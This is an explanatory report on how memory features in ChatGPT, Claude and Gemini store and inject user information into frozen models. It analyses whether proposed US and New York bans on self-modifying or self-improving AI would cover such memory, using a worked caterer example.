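# Chatbot memory features and whether bans on self-modifying AI would cover them

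## Frozen models, stored memory and the parts of a ban

Chatbot memory is a feature of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that keeps information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. A person who mentions a peanut allergy in March can ask for a noodle recipe in June and get one without peanuts. A self-modification ban forbids AI systems to change or improve themselves, or forbids people to build or run systems that do. The politicians who now propose such bans worry about AI that builds more capable AI. But what a law covers depends on its wording, and an assistant that answers differently in June because of something it stored in March has, in one ordinary sense, changed itself.

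The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broad bill against superintelligent AI in September, and in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improving AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. Memory features are part of widely used products. OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), though the company's method can count one person twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

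### Weights and training

The assistants run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. How a model responds to its input depends on its weights, numerical parameters that, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), capture what the model has learned and set how it prioritises different aspects of what it reads. A large model has many billions of them. To set the weights, the developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Computers repeat this step, called gradient descent, over a vast body of text. Later training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights on smaller sets of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

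Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay as they are. Developers could in principle update them continually, but *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), says that most agents run on frozen models because updating the weights is costly and complex. When an assistant's weights do change, it is usually because the developer has trained and released a new version.

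A frozen model also keeps no record of its own use. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) describes models of one common design as stateless, because the internal representation they compute while processing a text disappears afterwards and nothing carries over to the next session unless a designer adds a place to store it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, calls language models in general memory-less functions. Without added storage, a model that processed the message about the allergy in March is the same in June as it was before that message.

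### How stored text changes a reply

A model's context is everything it reads when producing a reply, including the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any text the service adds without showing it to the user. Apart from chance, the reply is a function f(θ, c) of the model's weights θ and the context c. Training changes θ. *Memento-Skills* observes that when θ is fixed, any adaptation has to come from the input.

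Persistent memory works by adding stored text to the model's context. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in March, and the service writes a line such as "has a peanut allergy" in a file or database outside the model. When the user asks for a noodle recipe in June, the service's software fetches that line and places it in the context with the company's instructions and the user's question. The model processes this text and produces a recipe without peanuts. It may also leave out cashews as a precaution. The model's weights are the same in June as they were in March. If the user deletes the stored line in July, a recipe requested in August could include peanuts again.

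Van Duijn and colleagues call the software that does this fetching and assembling the "harness". In their scheme, an agent is a language model plus a harness, which builds the prompt, keeps track of state, calls outside tools and processes the answers. The distinction matters for any ban because an assistant's memory is usually stored in the harness and its files, not in the model, which is what most people mean by "the AI".

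Stored text can do more than supply facts. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes that examples of behaviour retrieved from memory can strongly influence what a model does next, without changing its parameters. The system in *Memento-Skills* relies on this effect. Given a task, the agent retrieves a relevant skill from an external library, carries it out through the frozen model, and uses the feedback to revise the library, so that later attempts start from better instructions. The paper compares this to "levelling up in a game without upgrading your character." Such a library is much more elaborate than a note about peanuts, but both affect the model's behaviour only through c and leave θ unchanged.

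How different are the two routes, in the end? *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a way to compare them. It values context and weights in the same unit, the number of bits that each saves the model when it predicts answers to questions held back for testing, and derives one formula that covers both:

average saving = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is a correction to the model's general expectations about what answers look like. Even a context irrelevant to the question can supply it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its stored information would allow. By this accounting, a sentence in a file and an adjustment to the weights can improve the model's predictions equally. A legislator might still care about the differences between them, because a user can read and delete the sentence, whereas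 isolating one fact among billions of weights is hard.

Information from conversations can also end up in the weights. A developer can collect conversations and fine-tune a model on them, a process that *A Theory of Appropriateness* likens to sleep, when the brain replays recent experience and gradually moves it into long-term storage. A product that did this would have a memory in the weights, and the peanut example would no longer describe it. For this reason, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes memory by four separate properties instead of treating it as one thing in one place. The properties are where the information is stored, how long it lasts, how it is written and how the model accesses it. The allergy note is stored outside the weights, lasts until someone deletes it, is written by the service's software and reaches the model through the context.

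### Recursive self-improvement

Most proposed bans are motivated by fear of a different process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that the important feature is speed, because AI works much faster than people and the more of the research it takes over, the sooner the next version arrives. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to the agency's explainer, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic defined leading as completing most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

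The companies disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" covers. Some apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others reserve it for AI that works to improve models fully autonomously. Under the broad definition, the process is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Academic usage is even looser. Van Duijn and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement cycle" to label a diagram that links an agent's reasoning, acting and interacting.

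An allergy note makes one person's recipes safer, but it doesn't make the model better at AI research or help produce a successor model. A ban limited to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense would therefore not cover chatbot memory. A ban could cover it if the drafter leaves the term undefined, as Reason says the Sanders-Casar bill does, or uses a broader and more familiar verb such as "modify".

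### Five questions to put to a ban

A hypothetical ban might read "no AI system may modify itself". To apply it, a court or regulator would have to know whom it binds, which act it forbids, which object it protects, at what threshold it applies and whose approval lifts it. The wording makes none of these clear, and each gap leaves it uncertain whether the ban covers the peanut note.

A ban on self-modifying AI grammatically binds the AI, but no court can fine a program, so the duty has to fall on the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs the assistant (often the same company, but many firms build products on another firm's model), or conceivably the user. Real proposals vary here. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, addresses any "person or entity" that develops or deploys a forbidden system. *'Civilizational extinction risk'*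 (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act as aimed in part at models that change certain things on their own. This difference matters a good deal for memory, because either the user or the model can decide what gets saved. If a user types "remember that I can't eat peanuts" and ordinary software files the sentence, a person made the change. If the model picks the fact out of a chat and files it unasked, the AI looks much more like the one making the change.

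"Modify" is the widest of the verbs a drafter might choose, since it covers trivial changes and changes for the worse. "Improve" requires a standard of comparison. The June recipe is better for the person with the allergy, but the assistant would score no higher on a general test of cooking knowledge. "Learn" is the riskiest of the three, even though it might sound technical. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt how they act, and they describe a growing role for learning during use, after training has finished. Researchers also routinely speak of in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. *Memory in Large Language Models* records one explanation for this ability, which is that the model internally carries out something close to gradient descent while its weights stay fixed. If "learn" is used in this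 sense, a ban on AI that learns could cover a single conversation with no stored memory.

What a ban on self-modification covers also depends on what "itself" means. If it means the weights, saving the peanut note doesn't change them. If it means the code, the note is still probably outside the ban, since it is data that the code reads. If it means "the system", the answer is less clear, because a harness and its files are arguably as much a part of the assistant as the model is. Khanna's proposal is narrower and would protect a model's core objectives, containment and shutdown controls. An allergy has no bearing on any of these, but a stored request for blunt criticism slightly alters what the assistant aims at, which raises the question of whether the request is an objective. Some memory designs are even harder to classify. Jeong built a memory that stores numbers instead of sentences.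 Small trained add-ons feed it into a frozen model, and it keeps accumulating during use while the original weights stay the same. Whether that memory belongs to the model, the system or neither depends on how those terms are defined.

The invented sentence has no threshold, so a single stored line would violate it. Drafters can set a threshold by size, duration, capability or risk. The Sanders-Casar summary sets it by capability, covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Reason, the bill's text also covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The peanut note would fall far below a threshold based on actual capability. But under a "could lead to" test, people could argue about whether the ban covers other kinds of memory, such as a growing store of notes on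 how to do technical work well, because the test depends on what the notes might lead to rather than what they do today.

Approval is the part of a ban that drafters most easily forget. Read literally, "no AI system may modify itself" applies even if the user, the company and the government all consent. Khanna's ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Approving a memory feature as a whole is an ordinary regulatory task, but approving every stored change in a service with more than a billion weekly users is impossible unless the law accepts the user's click on "save" as approval.

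An activity falls under a ban only if it meets all five parts, so defining one part narrowly can be enough to exclude chatbot memory. The rule "No AI system may modify its own weights" does not cover the peanut note, regardless of what it leaves open about persons, thresholds and consent. It also does not cover the skill library in *Memento-Skills*, which a legislator may be less willing to exempt because it was built to make an agent better at its work.

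People who disagree about self-modification largely disagree about which part of a ban should limit its scope. On one view, an AI modifies itself only when its weights or code change. On another, any lasting change in the system's behavior counts, wherever the cause is stored. On the third, a ban should cover only changes that speed up AI development or weaken human control, however those changes are made.

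## What ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants store and how they use it

"Memory" refers to several different features. ChatGPT's first, in early 2024, was a list of short notes like the line about the peanut allergy. As of December 2026, the main assistants also write running summaries of their users and search old conversations, and Gemini can use a user's email and photographs. A ban could cover the summaries but not the notes.

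### From saved notes to running profiles

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024. Those users could tell the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI launched the feature fully in April 2024, and by 5 September it was available on both free and paid plans. OpenAI calls the stored notes "saved memories" and shows them to the user as a list.

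On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, even those that had added nothing to the saved list. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version on 3 June that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI calls the method "dreaming". A background process goes through the chat history and writes up what seems worth keeping. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a stronger version, the 2025 process supplemented the saved list but never worked well enough alone. The stronger version began reaching paying users in the United States in June 2026. Free users were to follow after OpenAI had cut the computing they needed about fivefold. The new version added a memory summary page, where users can read and correct the highlights. Some users can still switch back to the old list, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory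 in ChatGPT*.

From 11 August 2025, subscribers to some of Anthropic's paid plans could ask Claude to search their earlier conversations. Anthropic then added a written memory, which, according to its *Release notes*, reached Team plans on 11 September, Enterprise on 18 September, Max on 23 October and free users on 2 March 2026. This memory was a single summary of a user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries, sorted by category, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Since 25 August, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, has also used these entries when it runs on the company's servers.

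Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a group of chats and files about one piece of work. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential discussions separate from general operations, according to its launch announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*. ChatGPT has a similar option called project-only memory. One person can therefore have several memories with the same assistant, and a fact saved in one may be missing from the others.

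Google's Gemini can draw on three sources. The simplest is saved information, which a user types into a settings page or asks Gemini to remember during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. The second is past chats. Search Engine Journal reported that Gemini was already using these to personalise replies in August 2025, when Google began adding temporary chats that are not used for personalisation. The newest is Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Google launched it as a beta for paying US users on 14 January 2026.

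In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice president who announced the feature, describes using it while in line at a tyre shop, when he didn't know his minivan's tyre size. Gemini suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weather, mentioning road trips it had found in the family's photographs. It then read the van's number plate from a picture. None of this information came from anything Woodward had told the chatbot.

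Google made Personal Intelligence free for all US users in March (Google, 2026). The beta later expanded to most of the world, except the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to Google's FAQ. Gemini Live, the spoken version, had access to memories of past chats by June, when 9to5Google (2026) tested it. In November, Google added a memory summary of its own, which sorts what Gemini has gathered under headings such as work, relationships and interests, and includes a history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

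Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also added memory to their assistants. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) listed long-term memory among the features Microsoft was adding to Copilot, along with links to Gmail and Google Drive and the ability to book tickets. Meta AI and xAI's Grok have carried details from one conversation to another since the first half of 2025, and Meta AI can also use what a person does on Facebook and Instagram.

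### How a note gets written

The best public description of ChatGPT's 2024 memory mechanism came from Simon Willison, a software developer outside OpenAI, who published part of the hidden instructions that the company placed at the start of every ChatGPT conversation. The instructions described a tool named "bio" (Willison, 2024, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). To save something, the model writes a message to the tool, and ordinary software stores the text and adds it to the context of later conversations. When a user asks for a note by typing "remember that I'm allergic to peanuts", the model chooses the note's wording.

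OpenAI later said that ChatGPT added to its saved memories only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compared the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

Claude now also writes to memory during the conversation, without needing to be asked. In one example from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude updates its entry, and the next conversation starts from the new date. Users can still say "remember this" to save something directly.

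ChatGPT's dreaming runs in the background rather than in response to a single message. It looks across many conversations, so it can record something that no one chat made obvious. For example, if a person asks about school lunches in January, car seats in March and summer camps in May, a summary of the three chats might well say they are a parent, even though they never said so. Claude's daily summary, used until July 2026, could do this too. OpenAI has not published which model does the dreaming or what instructions it follows, but a language model almost certainly writes the output, since it is readable prose about a person.

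Personal Intelligence can also use data from outside conversations, which can lead to a different kind of error. Woodward gives the example of a parent whose photo library contains hundreds of pictures taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent actually loves a son who plays it. Until the user corrects this by telling Gemini "I don't like golf", the service could personalise its replies around a preference that the user never expressed and doesn't have.

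The companies also stop their assistants from saving some information. The peanut allergy, for example, is health information, which Claude does not store unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects. Anthropic illustrates the setting with a gluten allergy that Claude takes into account when planning meals. Claude will not save some things even on request, including criminal history and government ID numbers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In 2024 OpenAI said that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless a user explicitly asked. Gemini seems to be more permissive. A summary of one user's stored details could include health along with home, interests and preferences, according to a hands-on test, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026).

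### What an entry looks like and how it changes

Most stored memory is short, ordinary prose. A saved memory in ChatGPT is about a sentence long. An entry in Claude's current memory is a short file on one topic, which the user can open and edit. The summaries in ChatGPT and Gemini are longer and combine many details. Stored memory may also come to include images. In October 2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported an unfinished page in Gemini's app for managing text and pictures that a user had asked it to keep.

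The entry is usually a rewording of what the user said. For example, Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her memory summary in English.

Services also keep the conversations themselves, which can act as memory without a summary. Claude, for example, searches old chats directly. Android Authority found that by August 2026 Gemini had largely replaced its list of memories with an activity log, in which each item begins with "Prompted" and repeats what the user typed. The log made it hard to find a particular fact or rule from an earlier conversation.

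Keeping entries up to date turned out to be harder than writing them. In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that saved memories often went stale and could contradict each other, in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott. For example, a note that someone is in Singapore and needs dinner tonight is correct for a few hours, but two months later it could lead the assistant to recommend restaurants there after the user has left. The new version of dreaming revises such notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You’re going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, even though the user has said nothing new.

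Claude's memory entries change through conversation or when a user edits them by hand. If a user corrects a company's old name in one file, every later chat starts with the corrected name. Gemini users can edit the summary or type a request to add or remove something. When Ellis had Gemini remove the information about her cats, it could no longer provide the number she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats.

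These pages do not always show the whole memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may leave out details the assistant can still use. Gemini generates its summary when the user opens the page. Anthropic says Claude's list of topics shows everything Claude remembers, although the old chats it can search are stored separately.

### How stored text reaches the model

Once a service has a store of memories, it has to get the right ones into the model's context. With θ for the model's fixed weights, as before, and M for the stored memory, the whole cycle comes down to three steps:

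context = company instructions + selection from M + current conversation

reply = f(θ, context)

new M = update(M, current conversation)

The model often does more than the second line describes, because it also contributes to the other two. In the 2024 design, the model wrote the notes that later appeared in its context, and Claude now reads and rewrites its entries. A frozen model can therefore write part of its own future input.

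Products differ most in how they select which stored information to give the model. The simplest approach is to include everything every time. Claude's daily summary, for example, was added to every new conversation outside a project, regardless of topic. This works when the memory is a page long, but ten years of email and photos are far more than a model can sensibly read before each reply. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls this the "context packing problem".

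Assistants can also look up stored information only when it seems useful. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when OpenAI's system predicts that the result will improve the answer. According to Google, Gemini analyses the user's message to determine whether instructions, past chats or data from connected apps would help. Claude searches past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages related to the current request and adds them to the context before the model answers. The user can see each search as a separate step in the chat.

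Stored memories can also influence what the assistant does before it answers. If a ChatGPT user asks for a restaurant, the assistant may include the person's remembered location or diet in its web search. The memory then affects which pages the search returns as well as how the model interprets them.

None of the companies explains how its system scores one memory against another when selecting memories, or how much text it will include. When chiemi_baba asked about this on OpenAI's public forum, in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, another user replied with an interpretation of the help page. Anthropic says that the model reads Claude's new entries during conversations, but not whether it reads all of them at the start or opens each one when it becomes relevant.

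Outsiders have filled some of the gaps by testing. Willison concluded in September 2025 that the record of past chats ChatGPT carried forward left out its own replies. If so, the model's mistakes were less likely to carry over into the next conversation. That finding predates the 2026 version of dreaming and may no longer hold. Google warns that when someone deletes an email or photograph from a connected app, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect this. The delay suggests that Google keeps something derived from the data and does not go back to the original each time.

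### Shared weights, separate memories

None of these companies describes a product that changes a model's weights for one user. Google comes closest to ruling it out. According to Woodward, Gemini refers to a user's photos and emails to answer questions, but Google does not train the model on them directly. Google does train on some prompts and responses after filtering out personal data. Woodward says this is meant to teach the model that it can find a number plate when someone asks, without teaching it anyone's number.

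The ability to use memories is in the model's shared weights, while the memories themselves stay in each user's account. A developer can train a model to check memory for a user's diet before suggesting dinner, and every user gets that improvement with the next release. Depending on a user's settings, the companies may also use their conversations to train later models, but those models go to everyone and are not private versions for that user.

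The evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is less direct, but it also suggests that memories are stored outside the model's weights. Claude's entries are files that users can read and rewrite. Users can also move their memories from one company to another as plain text. Google's *Make the switch* explains that Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the other assistant, and the user then pastes the resulting summary back into Gemini. Claude has an import and export feature too. Memories in the weights could not be copied and pasted between rival models. They also would not work with every model in a menu, as Personal Intelligence does, because each model has its own weights.

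The storage required is another reason to doubt that anyone does this in secret. A private copy of a model with 100 billion weights, at one byte per weight, would take up 100 gigabytes, so copies for a billion users would take up 100 billion gigabytes. A company could store a much smaller set of numbers for each person, somewhat like the experimental memory that Jeong attached to a frozen model, and users might not notice. But nothing in the companies' documentation suggests that the main assistants work this way today.

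### One user from March to June

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A caterer uses an assistant that has every kind of memory discussed so far. At the beginning of March she asks it for lunch ideas and mentions that she can't eat peanuts. The model saves a line:

"Has a peanut allergy."

This is a saved fact, a stored statement about the user. It is true or false regardless of what the assistant does with it.

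A few days later she shares a draft menu. The assistant praises it warmly, and she replies that she would rather hear what is wrong. The model saves another line:

"Give blunt criticism of drafts. Start with the biggest problem."

Unlike the allergy, this line is a standing instruction, meaning a stored direction about how the assistant should behave. It will apply to menus, emails and anything else she drafts.

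In the middle of March she asks for a comparison of two suppliers. The assistant gets it wrong, because one of them has quoted a price per case and the other a price per kilogram. She points this out, the assistant redoes the sum, and the service stores a note:

"When comparing supplier quotes, check whether each price is per case or per kilogram. Then work out the total for the order."

This is a task lesson, a note the assistant keeps so that it can do a job better next time. It contains nothing about her, and any caterer or even a builder buying bricks could use it.

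Meanwhile a background process has been going through her chats. By April it has written an automatic profile, a summary of the user that the service writes and rewrites by itself:

"Runs a two-person catering business. Is catering a wedding for 60 guests on 20 June. Plans menus on Mondays."

She never asked for this or told the assistant about Mondays. The process inferred the pattern from the timing of her menu questions. In May she mentions in passing that the guest list has grown, and the next version of the profile lists 80 guests instead of 60.

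On 5 June she opens a new chat, pastes in two quotes for chicken and a draft of the wedding menu, and asks which supplier to use and whether the menu is ready. One supplier charges £42 for a 10-kilogram case. The other charges £4.60 a kilogram. Before the model sees her question, the service assembles a context along these lines:

1. The company's general instructions and today's date
2. "Has a peanut allergy."
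3. "Give blunt criticism of drafts. Start with the biggest problem."
4. "Runs a two-person catering business. Is catering a wedding for 80 guests on 20 June. Plans menus on Mondays."
5. "When comparing supplier quotes, check whether each price is per case or per kilogram. Then work out the total for the order."
6. Her message, with the two quotes and the draft menu

The reply begins with the menu's worst fault, that two people cannot plate three hot courses for 80 guests. It then allows a quarter of a kilogram of chicken per guest, or 20 kilograms in all. It recommends the supplier who sells by the case, because two cases cost £84, compared with £92 for the same amount from the other supplier. It ends by warning her that the satay sauce contains peanuts, so someone else will have to taste it.

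Each stored line changed the reply. Without the saved instruction, it might have begun with praise. With the old figure of 60 guests in her profile, she would have needed 15 kilograms, and the supplier who sells by the kilogram would have been cheaper, at £69 against £84 for two full cases. An automatic edit in May, which she may not have known about, therefore reversed the supplier recommendation in June.

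### Which assistants keep each kind

The caterer's assistant is a composite, and real products cover the four kinds unevenly.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | Yes, as a saved memory or part of the summary | Yes, in a topic file; health facts only if the user turns on sensitive topics | Yes, as saved information or part of the summary |
| Automatic profile | Yes, since April 2025 | Yes, as a daily summary from September 2025 and as topic files since July 2026 | Yes, from past chats and connected apps |
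| Standing instruction | Yes, in custom instructions or memory | Yes, as remembered preferences | Yes, in instructions or saved information |
| Task lesson | In part, as remembered formats for recurring work | In part in memory; more fully in skills | In skills |

Facts and instructions often share the same store. Gemini's saved information can include a user's occupation or favourite foods as well as a request for simple, informal language, according to Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or forget) everything you’ve said*. OpenAI groups "I’m vegetarian", which describes the user, with "don't bring up Stan again", which directs the assistant, as preferences that ChatGPT's memory can contain. Custom instructions are a separate feature. The user writes them, and the service does not update them from later chats.

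For the purposes of a ban, Claude's topic files amount to an automatic profile of the user. Claude writes them from conversations without being asked and revises them as things change, and together they cover the user's job, colleagues, projects and working style. They fit the definition less neatly than Claude's old daily summary did, because the description is spread across several files.

The task lesson is the hardest to classify. All three companies advertise memory that makes an assistant better at someone's work. In 2024 OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT preparing a user's monthly business reviews with the user's preferred charts and three takeaways for each chart. In Anthropic's example, a team explains once how it defines its metrics, and Cowork then uses those definitions in every quarterly presentation it builds. These notes improve the next attempt at the same job, but they record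 what a particular customer wants. That makes them closer to facts or instructions than to the caterer's note about prices, which would help anyone.

Skills, which Anthropic defines as stored directions for a repeatable task, come closer. Anthropic introduced them for Claude in October 2025, and since that December users of its browser extension have been able to record themselves doing a task so that Claude can repeat the steps. Gemini also has skills, and Google's help index now includes a guide to writing good ones and a page about moving to them from Gems, its earlier customised assistants. A person usually writes or demonstrates these skills. None of the three companies describes its ordinary chat memory as keeping lessons that the assistant has drawn from its own mistakes. That is what happened with the supplier quotes, and the research system *Memento-Skills* does it routinely.

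Anthropic's smart reports for businesses, in beta since September 2026, automatically analyse how a team uses Claude, including where sessions run into difficulty, and point out repeated patterns worth turning into shared skills. The customer can then decide whether to turn a pattern into a skill.

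## The view that only changes to weights or code count

On the narrowest view of self-modification, an AI system modifies itself only when its weights or its source code (the instructions that programmers write and computers run) change. The caterer's assistant compared supplier quotes more carefully in June than in March, but its weights and code had not changed, so on this view it did not modify itself. Everything it stored about the caterer counts as data that an unchanged system reads.

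### Fingerprints, customer records and a shared model

The main attraction of this view is that an inspector can check whether a company has followed the rule. Weights and code are files, and a standard function called a hash can compute a short string of characters, or fingerprint, from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Changing even one weight out of 100 billion gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint. A regulator could record the fingerprint of a model's weights in March and have the company compute it again in June. If the two match, the weights are the same.

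Inspectors can also use ordinary software to list every line of code that differs between two versions. They can subtract one set of weights from another to see which numbers have changed, although this reveals little about what the model will now do differently. A fingerprint can change even when the model's answers hardly do, because companies sometimes store weights at lower precision to save computing. Inspectors also need some assurance that the file with the right fingerprint is the one running on the company's servers.

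Stored memories have no fixed version to compare. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users caused one change to their memories a week, there would be about 2,000 changes a second, and a fingerprint covering the weights and the memories together would be out of date almost immediately.

A stored preference also resembles an ordinary customer record. An airline's booking system may record that a passenger is vegetarian, which changes the meal they get on every flight. Nobody would say that the airline had modified its software. "Has a peanut allergy" in a chatbot's memory is the same kind of entry. Privacy law may limit who sees it and how long the company keeps it, but those limits apply to the record, not to the program that reads it.

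The comparison is weaker for stored instructions. The airline's programmers decided in advance what the meal field could do. A language model can follow stored instructions written in ordinary language, so a user can add one that no programmer foresaw, such as a request to begin feedback on any draft with its biggest problem.

Changes to the weights also affect far more people, because all users share one model but keep separate memories. A bad round of training could worsen everyone's answers on release, and no user could undo it, while a wrong saved note worsens one person's answers until someone deletes it. A faulty process for writing notes could do as much damage as bad training, but that process is code, so the rule would cover it.

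### New York's approval rule

A bill in New York comes close to putting this view into law. Assembly Bill A3356, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), would require a state licence for "high-risk" AI systems. Clyde Vanel, a member of the Assembly, introduced it with two colleagues on 27 January 2025. Section 519 sorts changes to a licensed system's source code into four kinds:

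| Change | Definition | Approval by the secretary of state |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | Alters how the system, or a feature within it, makes decisions | Written consent, deemed given after 30 business days unless the secretary extends the time by up to 30 more |
| Upgrade | Adds features or functions | The same |
| Rewrite | Effectively creates a new version, or nullifies much of what the secretary found when first reviewing the system | A fresh review of up to 180 business days, with a possible extension of up to 180 days |
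| Update | Makes minor enhancements, corrections or cosmetic changes, or any other change meant to increase functionality, compatibility, security or performance | None |

Before a modification or upgrade, the company must tell the secretary what the change is for, which functions it adds or alters, and what new risks it brings. The company cannot add the change to a version in use without the secretary's consent. Silence counts as consent after about six weeks, or twelve if the secretary has asked for more time. A secretary who refuses must give reasons and explain how the company could get approval.

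This rule has all five parts of a ban. It bars the licensed company from modifying, upgrading or rewriting the source code of a high-risk system, beyond minor updates, unless the secretary consents. It requires approval for the company's changes but does not forbid an AI to change itself. An AI could write every line of an upgrade, and the company could release it once the secretary agreed.

One sentence in section 519 comes close to a ban by requiring companies to carry out all modifications, upgrades and rewrites in a "pre-production environment", meaning before the changed version is in use. If a live assistant rewrote its own decision-making code, its operator would probably be in breach, even if the change were harmless.

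The wording is older than ChatGPT's memory. Vanel introduced the previous version of the bill on 27 October 2023, more than three months before OpenAI began testing saved memories, according to the New York State Senate's page *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). Section 419 of that version, also on the Senate's legislation site, has the same approval rule and definitions almost word for word. The drafters are very unlikely to have had this feature in mind, and no court has applied the wording to it, so any conclusion about whether it covers memory is an interpretation.

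Neither version became law. The Assembly last referred A8195 to its Science and Technology Committee on 3 January 2024 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*). A3356 was in the same committee at its latest recorded action, on 7 January 2026 (LegiList, *A 3356*), and the legislature has since adjourned (LegiScan, *New York Legislature*). Legiplex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* lists no companion bill in the Senate, and Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) describes bills introduced in only one house as mainly symbolic, with no chance of passing. A3356 will lapse when the two-year term ends in 2026, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027 under a new number (New York City Bar Association, *New York State Legislative Process*).

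New York did enact a different AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and publish a justification within 30 days of changing one. These requirements apply to the plan, whereas A3356 would have had an official examine each significant change to the code.

### Launching a memory feature and saving a memory

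Under section 519, launching a memory feature would need consent but using it would not. The note-saving tool behind ChatGPT's first memory was new code that gave the system a new function, which fits the definition of an upgrade. If the bill had been in force and ChatGPT had been licensed under it, OpenAI would have needed consent even for its first limited test, because a version that only some users can try is still available to the public.

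Later additions would have needed separate consent. Anthropic launched Claude's chat search and written memory only a month apart, so the secretary could easily have been reviewing both at once.

A company's one good argument against all this would be that a memory feature is an exempt "update", because that category ends with any other change intended to increase the system's functionality or performance. Taken literally, those words would exempt nearly every upgrade and leave the approval rule covering almost nothing, so a court would probably limit them to changes like the minor ones listed just before. Correcting the way ChatGPT handles dates in its notes would then be an update, while letting it draw on all past conversations would be an upgrade. Anthropic's replacement of Claude's daily summary with separate entries in July 2026 could count as either.

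Once the secretary has approved the feature, a new memory entry needs no consent. The definitions of "modify" and "upgrade" both require a particular effect and a change to the source code, and a memory entry can produce the effect without changing the code. The easiest case is a saved fact such as "Has a peanut allergy", which leads the assistant to decide differently about satay sauce but leaves the code unchanged.

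The same conclusion applies to the automatic profile. The background process that corrected the wedding's guest count ran its existing code on new information, and section 519 does not distinguish between notes the user requests and notes the service writes unprompted.

The standing instruction is harder to classify because its purpose is to change how the assistant judges drafts. "Give blunt criticism of drafts" works much like a line of code written in English. The company's hidden instructions are also English text, and a regulator might well want to treat those as source code, since editing them can alter the assistant's behaviour for everyone. The user's instruction appears in the same context. A drafter could distinguish the two by who supplies the text and how many people it affects, but A3356 contains no such test. A user's saved request is not source code in the ordinary meaning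 of the term.

The task lesson is also not covered if the assistant stores it as a sentence. If the assistant instead saved the lesson about supplier quotes as a short program that converts every price to a price per kilogram, the program would plainly be source code, and it would change how the assistant compares quotes. The bill does not settle whether a program in one customer's account is part of the source code "of the system".

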